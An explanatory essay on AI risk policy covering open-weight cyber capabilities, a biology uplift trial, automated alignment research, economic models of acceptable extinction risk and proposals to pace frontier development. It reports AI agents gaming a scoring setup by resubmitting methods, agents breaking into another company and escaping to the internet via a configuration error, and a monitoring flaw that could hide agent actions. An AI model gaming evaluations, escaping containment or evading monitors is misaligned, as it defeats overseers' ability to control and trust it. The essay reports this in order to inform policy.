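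The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks that test particular cyber skills. On these, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the simulations as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that either model could attack a well-protected company.

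The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The difference between $46 and $1.19 hardly matters to a criminal with a single valuable target, but a criminal who wants to attack thousands of small businesses could make nearly 39 times as many attempts for the same money.

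AISI warned that the small gap might grow, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in cyber skills in April 2026. A later test supports that warning. AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3 was better at developing attacks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 had come close to the leaders on a general index of AI performance, so a small overall gap can hide a large one in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

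Criminals are already using widely available AI tools. In November, the FBI warned that hackers were using an open-source AI program to automate break-ins, AND Magazine reports. Closed models also provide dangerous information. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got information useful for planning terrorist attacks from all four within 12 hours, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI replied that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT. Newer models may have better safeguards, but they protect people only if attackers can no longer use the old models.

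### What would keep spreading after a halt

Even if every developer stopped trying to build models more capable than today's best, dangerous capabilities would continue to spread. Open-weight developers would keep catching up with the frontier, and falling prices would let more people run the resulting models more often. AISI estimates that open-weight models would match today's frontier cyber skills in about half a year, though the Kimi K3 result suggests it could take longer.

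After that, the danger from each attacker would have a rough upper limit, because nobody could obtain a stronger model. That limit would still rise somewhat as people built better tools around the existing models, and the number of attackers could also grow.

A stable limit on AI capability would help slow defenders. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable software. If attackers obtain each new generation of cyber skills about six months after it appears, the hospital is always at least six months late. If capability stops advancing, the hospital is exposed for six months and then catches up.

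However, the limit holds only if every developer stops. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even if the leading developers recognise a model as uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, falling costs will eventually let someone else build it. In the table above, a developer with $65 million reaches the old frontier after two years and can go past it in the third. A halt by a few companies would therefore delay the most dangerous models, but the delay would get harder to extend as more developers could afford to build them.

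### Danger on paper and danger in a laboratory

A model that can explain how to do something harmful may not enable an ordinary person to do it. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

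Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The models had done well on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video.

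AI may still have helped people in the trial. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

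The participants had free access to models without filters, but most still didn't become competent. This is reassuring about the spread of mid-2025 models among novices, but it is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

It also doesn't carry over to cyberattacks, where an AI agent can do the whole job on a computer. The events of July showed that agents could break into a real company without human help. A lack of lab skill and equipment still makes it hard to carry out a biological attack using information from a model, but little except the target's own defences prevents a cyberattack.

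### Can more capable AI reduce the risk?

The main safety argument for continuing is that more capable AI can protect people from less capable AI. Leading developers reach new capabilities first, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers have models that can exploit them. Pilz, Heim and Brown think this could work in cybersecurity but may fail in biology. Even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model.

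Researchers could also use AI to make other AI systems safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which has two authors at Anthropic, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on training methods to make a small open-weight model behave better. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

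The agents received a score for how much of the problem each method fixed:

*share fixed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)*

A method that raised a model's honesty from 60 per cent of cases to 80 per cent had fixed half of the problem. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

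The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs less than $1,000, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

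The contest favoured the agents because they could test a method, see its score and try again, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was probably luck. The agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of cases, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

A larger limitation is that the agents worked only on problems that benchmarks already measure. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable model is secretly planning something. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing safety research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would trust a dangerous model because of that research. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone,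 and a more capable agent's mistakes might be harder to spot.

### Would existing models be enough?

Existing models already seem capable enough for the kind of work that Chen and colleagues tested. Opus 4.8 was on sale when they published the study. In a separate experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early, partly trained version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a broad test of behaviour, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

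That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use today's AI to control tomorrow's, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. The experiment therefore gives little idea of whether Sonnet 5 could do the same for a model several years ahead of it. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

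The argument is also partly circular. Much of the safety research that might need more capable AI is about the dangers of more capable AI, so it is much less urgent if nobody builds such models. The exception is research on problems with the models people already use, and existing models can do a lot of that cheaply. For example, developers could have them run millions of tests for known kinds of misbehaviour.

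Cheap AI can help with cyber defence too. According to AND Magazine, a security firm used GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model than Astra, to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. A second firm found the same flaw independently, so attackers might soon have found it as well. The discovery helped only the websites whose owners installed the fix. Many owners lack the staff or time to do that, and a more capable model doesn't solve that problem.

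Defenders need a better model if attackers might get one. A bank can't rely on Sol to find every flaw that a rival government's Astra could exploit. So as long as others continue capability research, it can make sense for each developer or country to continue too as a defence, even if all of them would be safer if everyone stopped.

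## How much risk would the benefits justify?

Two people who agree on how dangerous a new AI is can still disagree about building it if they value its benefits differently. Under standard economic assumptions, the highest acceptable chance of human extinction ranges from well under 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The figure depends mostly on whether AI would make lives much longer, and on whether stopping would lose the benefits for good or only delay them. The more benefit cheap AI provides, the less risk is worth taking to build something more capable.

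### Trading growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked when faster economic growth would be worth a chance of extinction. He is not the Benjamin Jones who modelled research.

In his first model, AI makes consumption (the goods and services people use) grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. To compare the two, he needs a value for life. US policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. It makes sense to keep using the AI as long as:

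*δ·v(c) ≤ g*

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and g is the growth rate. At first, δ is 1 per cent and v(c) is 6, so the expected loss each year is equal to 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. If δ were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent and it would be best to stop at once.

As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing:

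*u(c) = 6 + ln c*, if γ = 1

*u(c) = 7 − 1/c*, if γ = 2

Today's consumption is set to 1, and being dead counts as zero wellbeing. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With the first function, logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With the second, doubling today's consumption raises wellbeing from 6 to 6.5, and all later growth, however large, can add at most another 0.5.

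This difference greatly changes the answer. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones (2025) explained in slides that extra consumption matters less as people get richer, since they do not need a fourth flat-screen television. Growiec and Prettner (2025) found the same pattern with a separate model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. When γ was above 1, the benefits justified very little extinction risk, however much AI accelerated growth.

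In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
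| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value as they add up, the way extra consumption does. Deaths from cancer and deaths from AI both take away years of life, so fewer cancer deaths can directly offset the risk from AI. Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

The model assumes that death rates fall as soon as people adopt the AI, although drug trials can take many years. If death rates fell ten years later, the same method would lower the limit from 29 per cent to about 26 per cent. A moderate delay therefore matters much less than whether AI can extend lives at all.

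### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. He begins with Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit it. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

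What society should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

*s / (1 − s) = η·δ·V*

V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. δ is the chance of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying V by Jones's cautious figures of 1 per cent for δ and 0.01 for η gives spending of about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

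His main estimate is much higher. He assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over a decade and that spending could eliminate half of that risk. Under those assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would cut the risk to 0.67 per cent. This estimate counts only people alive now. If he also counts a future generation as large as today's population, optimal spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

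Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP on safety work was worthwhile in about two thirds of the simulations. One per cent of GDP is half of what the whole AI industry spends. If the next step in capability is acceptable only with safety work on this scale, the cost of that step should include the safety work.

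### How cheap AI lowers the limit

Jones compares advanced AI with ordinary growth but doesn't consider what cheap existing AI would add. The following calculation uses his utility functions and value of life, but it is not in his papers.

Suppose advanced AI would raise consumption to ten times today's level, while existing AI would double it once it was cheap and widespread. If p is the chance of extinction, building advanced AI is worthwhile when:

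*(1 − p)·u(10) > u(2)*

With logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk would be ln 10 / (6 + ln 10), or about 28 per cent, if cheap AI added nothing to consumption. If cheap AI doubled consumption, the limit would be ln 5 / (6 + ln 10), or about 19 per cent. With γ at 2, the corresponding limits would be 13 and 6 per cent.

| What cheap AI does to consumption | Limit if γ = 1 | Limit if γ = 2 | Limit if γ = 3 |
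|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Raises it by 10% | 27% | 12% | 6.3% |
| Doubles it | 19% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Raises it fivefold | 8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Cheap AI lowers the limit on acceptable risk because it already provides the first and most valuable part of the gain. Advanced AI would then add less to people's lives, and they would lose more if it went wrong because their lives would already be better.

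These limits cover the whole rise to tenfold consumption, which would probably take many new models. If it took ten equally risky models, a total risk limit of 5.8 per cent would allow only about 0.6 per cent for each. So a company can't use the benefits of a distant superintelligence to justify a 5 per cent risk from its next model.

### Does the result hold up?

Cheap AI may deliver benefits worth far less than a doubling of consumption. Stanford HAI estimates that US consumers gain $172 billion a year from AI, about 0.9 per cent of US consumption. That figure leaves out gains inside businesses and should grow with wider use, but a doubling would be more than 100 times as large. If cheap AI never added more than 1 per cent to consumption, the limit with γ at 2 would stay at about 13 per cent.

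The calculation also assumes that both kinds of AI provide some of the same gains. If advanced AI instead multiplied whatever cheap AI had achieved, consumption would reach 20 times today's level. The limit would then be 26 per cent with logarithmic utility, so cheap AI would hardly affect it. With γ at 2, the limit would still be only 6.5 per cent, because raising consumption beyond ten times today's level adds so little utility.

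Advanced AI could also bring smaller benefits than expected. If it had an even chance of raising consumption tenfold or adding nothing to what cheap AI had achieved, the limit on acceptable risk with γ at 2 would fall from 5.8 to 3 per cent.

A more serious objection is that further capability may save lives. In Jones's second model, halving the death rate raises the limit to 29 per cent when γ is 2. But existing AI, specialised systems and ordinary medical research might save some of those lives anyway, so only the deaths that more capable AI alone could prevent, or prevent sooner, count in favour of building it. If these other methods achieved half of the reduction in the death rate, the limit would be about 18 per cent, and if they achieved all of it, about 4 per cent.

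Stopping also has risks, so what matters is how much risk going on would add. Suppose there were a 5 per cent chance of extinction even after a halt, perhaps because somebody secretly continued the research. If γ were 2 and cheap AI doubled consumption, it would be worth going on at a total risk of up to 10.5 per cent, which is still only 5.5 percentage points more than the risk of stopping.

The difference in risk between continuing and stopping depends on who is deciding. If one company stops while its rivals continue, most of the danger remains, so that company's own research may add little risk. For a government that could stop every company, the difference would be much larger.

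### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets far higher limits on acceptable risk by focusing on how long people live. He considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Building it would therefore raise life expectancy as long as:

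*(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true for any chance of extinction below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Average life expectancy breaks even at these points, but people would not necessarily take that much risk willingly. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he gives less weight to each additional year of life, the best launch dates usually move a little later.

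People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In his simplest model of timing, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

*p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)*

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and k is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, launching immediately is best.

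Cheap AI could also change these answers. If existing AI helped doctors raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the threshold under the same formula would be 10 per cent. If the initial risk were 20 per cent, the best delay would grow from eight months to about six and a half years. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments from other sources could make the best date considerably later.

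His model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and the same risk of death every year, which means 2.5 per cent of them die each year. That would be about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Using the actual death rate would lower the threshold from 19 to about 6 per cent, although the threshold would rise as today's population aged.

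People who are old or seriously ill would gain more from an early launch than people who are young and healthy, because they may not survive a delay. In Jones's model, the gain also depends on income. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to an average American but only two and a half to someone who consumes half as much. If AI carried a 2 per cent yearly risk, only the poorer person would benefit from going on, assuming they received the extra growth.

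Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, where the risk is 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

But this advice relies on the system being harmless until launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A system that can escape while researchers study it is already dangerous during the pause. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI development abhorrent in present circumstances and reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of it.

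### Counting people who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every future generation from living. Bostrom leaves this out of his calculations, but he notes that his 2003 essay showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would use up one hundred-thousandth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by just a thousandth of a percentage point. But the same delay could be terrible for people alive today, 22 per cent of whom would die during it under Bostrom's assumptions.

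Delay still puts future generations at risk, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed this background danger against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

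Suppose other disasters have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, while the risk from AI starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year, waiting removes 0.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds only 0.1 points of other risk. To protect future generations, people should wait 15 years, until the AI risk is down to about 1 per cent. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, launching immediately is best in Bostrom's model, mainly because it counts only the lives of people alive today.

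Jones found that giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would live longer.

The 91 per cent figure depends on his comparison between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. But a society that stopped could change its mind once it knew how to build the AI safely, and its descendants would still get the longer lives, whereas extinction would be permanent.

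One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom told a different critic that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it may be part of a more plausible view. That seems reasonable, since most people care about both their parents and the survival of humanity, and they have no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

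### When waiting brings knowledge

A risk can be low enough to accept and still be worth postponing. Suppose experts think an advanced AI is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The average risk is 5 per cent, just below the 5.8 per cent limit when γ is 2 and cheap AI doubles consumption. On the scale used above, building it now has an expected value of 6.56, compared with 6.5 for stopping.

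Suppose two years of research would show which case is true. People could then build the AI if it was safe and keep using cheap AI if it wasn't. That plan is worth 6.7 on average, or slightly less after allowing for the two-year delay. Waiting is clearly better, even though building immediately would pass the test.

Waiting has an advantage because, unlike extinction, it is reversible. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when some of its harms are irreversible. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. Houlden reported an error in his code in 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

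However, the two years of waiting in the example are valuable only if they produce a reliable answer and somebody acts on it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models repeated safety tests, in which a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests improved the expected outcome by between 0.06 and 3.6 per cent, and justified launching earlier in some cases and later in others. Small gains are unsurprising, because a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass each test nine times out of ten.

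When AI is cheap, people lose less from this kind of waiting, because existing models can keep improving their lives during a pause. Researchers can also use those models to look for dangers. But if the main benefit of advanced AI is a cure that existing models can't find, the people who needed that cure are still harmed by the delay.

### Which assumptions drive the disagreement?

In the table's base case, γ is 2, cheap AI doubles consumption, and advanced AI raises it tenfold. Each of the other rows changes only what it describes. All the figures are illustrative and use Jones's value of life.

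| Assumption | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.8% |
| Cheap AI adds nothing | 13% |
| Logarithmic utility | 19% |
| Advanced AI brings unlimited consumption | 7.1% |
| Only advanced AI can double lifespans | 53% |
| Only advanced AI can extend remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
| Stopping delays the tenfold gain by 100 years, and everyone in the next 10,000 years counts equally | 0.06% |
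| As in the row above, but advanced AI also doubles lifespans | 0.5% |

Cheap AI more than halves the limit in the starting case, but assumptions about lifespans and future generations affect it far more. People who count only those alive today, and believe that only superintelligence can defeat ageing, will accept almost any risk, while people who count future generations, and expect humanity to get the same benefits eventually, will accept almost none. Learning how much richer AI could make the world is unlikely to change either group's mind.

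Better estimates of the danger may not help much either. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. If the limit is 5.8 per cent, the lower estimate justifies going on and the higher one does not, but if the limit is 53 or 0.06 per cent, both estimates lead to the same decision.

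## What could be done instead of pushing at full speed?

A company that believes everyone is developing AI too fast can still fall behind its competitors if it slows down alone. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for shared limits on the most capable models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), yet neither company has stopped capability research. Governments could reduce that disadvantage by holding every leading developer to the same rules. Proposals range from banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to making models cheaper and more reliable instead.

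### Why developers keep going

Suppose two companies sell equally good models and each earns $10 billion a year. Either can develop a more capable model for $1 billion. If only one does, it takes $6 billion of profit from the other. Each new model also brings expected harm of $1 billion to each company and $10 billion to everyone else, after counting what users gain from it.

| Who develops a new model | Company A | Company B | Everyone else |
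|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| Only A | $14 billion | $3 billion | −$10 billion |
| Both | $7 billion | $7 billion | −$20 billion |

Whatever B does, A ends up $4 billion better off by developing the model. B is in the same position, so both go ahead, and each makes $7 billion instead of $10 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company goes ahead whenever:

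*value of the lead > cost of the model + the company's own share of the harm*

A fine of more than $4 billion per model would stop both companies from racing and leave both richer, since neither would have to pay it. A company can therefore be sincere in asking for a law against racing even while it races.

Cheap models that come close to the frontier can weaken the incentive to race. Suppose a lead brings in $12 billion a year in extra profit and lasts six months, making it worth $6 billion. If half of that profit disappears because customers settle for cheaper models, and a rival catches up in three months, the lead is worth only $1.5 billion. That is less than the $2 billion a new model costs its maker in development and harm, so neither company would build it.

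Cheap AI also makes it harder for a company to stop improving its models. Open-weight models would probably match most of today's frontier performance within about a year, and any hosting firm could then offer what the company sells. The company would need a better model to keep its profit margin.

A short lead may be worth far more than the sales it brings, because a company that automates its own research first might stay ahead for good. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that states similarly fear falling behind in military power. Cheap models are therefore more likely to weaken the race to sell better office assistants than the race to automate AI research.

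### Banning superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Aguirre would stop somewhat earlier, by forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He thinks nobody could control a system far more capable than people, because nobody could understand or predict it.

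Under his plan, developers would have to report how much computing power they used to train and run AI, and governments would cap both. The cap on running models would limit how fast AI could operate and how capable it could become. Security features built into the chips, like those in modern phones, could enforce the caps. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies.

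A fixed cap on training computation would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient every year, a developer who stayed within the cap could do the equivalent of 22 times as much training after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which might eventually restrict ordinary uses of AI, or limit research on algorithms, which would also slow the fall in prices.

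One option is to set limits according to what models can do in tests. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that Amodei prefers this approach, but would use it to block models without adequate safeguards. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

Any such system gives a regulator a lot of power. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. The objection applies even more strongly to a ban. Aguirre points out that governments already forbid or restrict things such as space weapons and the bioengineering of humans, but those examples don't show how to keep a powerful AI regulator honest.

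### Building tools instead

Aguirre wants companies to keep developing AI, but to build what he calls Tool AI. It can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, which he considers dangerous together. AlphaFold qualifies because it does only one job. A chatbot that covers almost every subject can also qualify if a person decides what happens next. Aguirre expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education.

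He would encourage companies to build them by changing who pays for harm. Developers of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability, which means they would pay for damage even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. In the example above, a company liable for all $12 billion of expected harm would no longer build the new model for a $6 billion gain.

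Liability can't deter the worst outcomes, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction, and a small company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a lesser catastrophe. Caps or licences would have to cover those cases.

Programmers can also easily make a general tool much more autonomous by writing software that lets it plan, act and check the results in a loop. Companies already sell agents that work this way because customers want to delegate whole jobs. Since Aguirre wrote his essay, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company without human help, so developers have already combined much of the autonomy and generality that he wanted to keep apart.

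His answer is to combine tools into larger systems that people still oversee. That would preserve many of the benefits, but the people could become a bottleneck, as they do in Benjamin Jones's model of research.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down together to gain an extra year or two for safety work. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

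Less than a week later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies for making an illegal agreement. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down for safety, because customers would get less for their money, but they don't mind if a company decides to slow down on its own.

The suit raises a real difficulty. In the example above, each company makes $3 billion more when neither develops a new model, much as companies in a cartel make more when they stop competing. Unlike a cartel, the agreement also spares everyone else $20 billion of harm, but a court can't easily measure that harm. A law would solve the legal problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement with each other. Amodei had asked the US government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them.

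In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out what a law should contain. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He wants developers to assess the risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government-approved testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees. Authorities could block training as well as releases.

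Amodei's most original proposal is to slow the use of AI to build its own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models, with an exception for safety research. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

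A fixed wait slows research more when research is moving faster. If new generations arrive every 180 days, a 90-day wait stretches the gap to 270 days and cuts the pace by up to a third. If AI has shortened the gap to 30 days, the same wait stretches it to 120 days and cuts the pace by up to three quarters. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cut the pace by at most 7 per cent with a 180-day gap and 32 per cent with a 30-day gap. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

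David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that big companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses making many small custom models can't. Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier. That answers much of the objection, but he would let the regulator decide where the frontier begins, so the makers of open-weight models can't yet tell whether they would be covered.

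UA.News also quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and many voters distrust the industry. But some of the lobbying has been private. In October, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to change it.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic isn't cautious enough. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it stays near the frontier and shows rivals that responsible practices are possible. He objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

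### Continuing only when safety conditions are met

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise in tiers as safety methods improved. Before entering a new tier, a company would have to prove that its safeguards could handle the risks, starting by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. Engineers call this kind of evidence-backed argument a safety case.

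OpenAI suggests tracking capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate it differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Perplexity is also another way of expressing loss, and average loss can fall only slightly while a particular skill improves a lot. A model could stay within its tier and still become much better at hacking, so regulators would need to test for dangerous skills directly.

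The proposal doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In 2026, the companies set their own conditions and decided when they had met them.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the price of running AI falls fivefold a year, it would take about six weeks to offset that extra cost. Monitoring therefore looks affordable, although OpenAI said its wider security work had brought "great cost and delays".

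OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

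Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It says it will wait longer if its security and alignment aren't good enough by then. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

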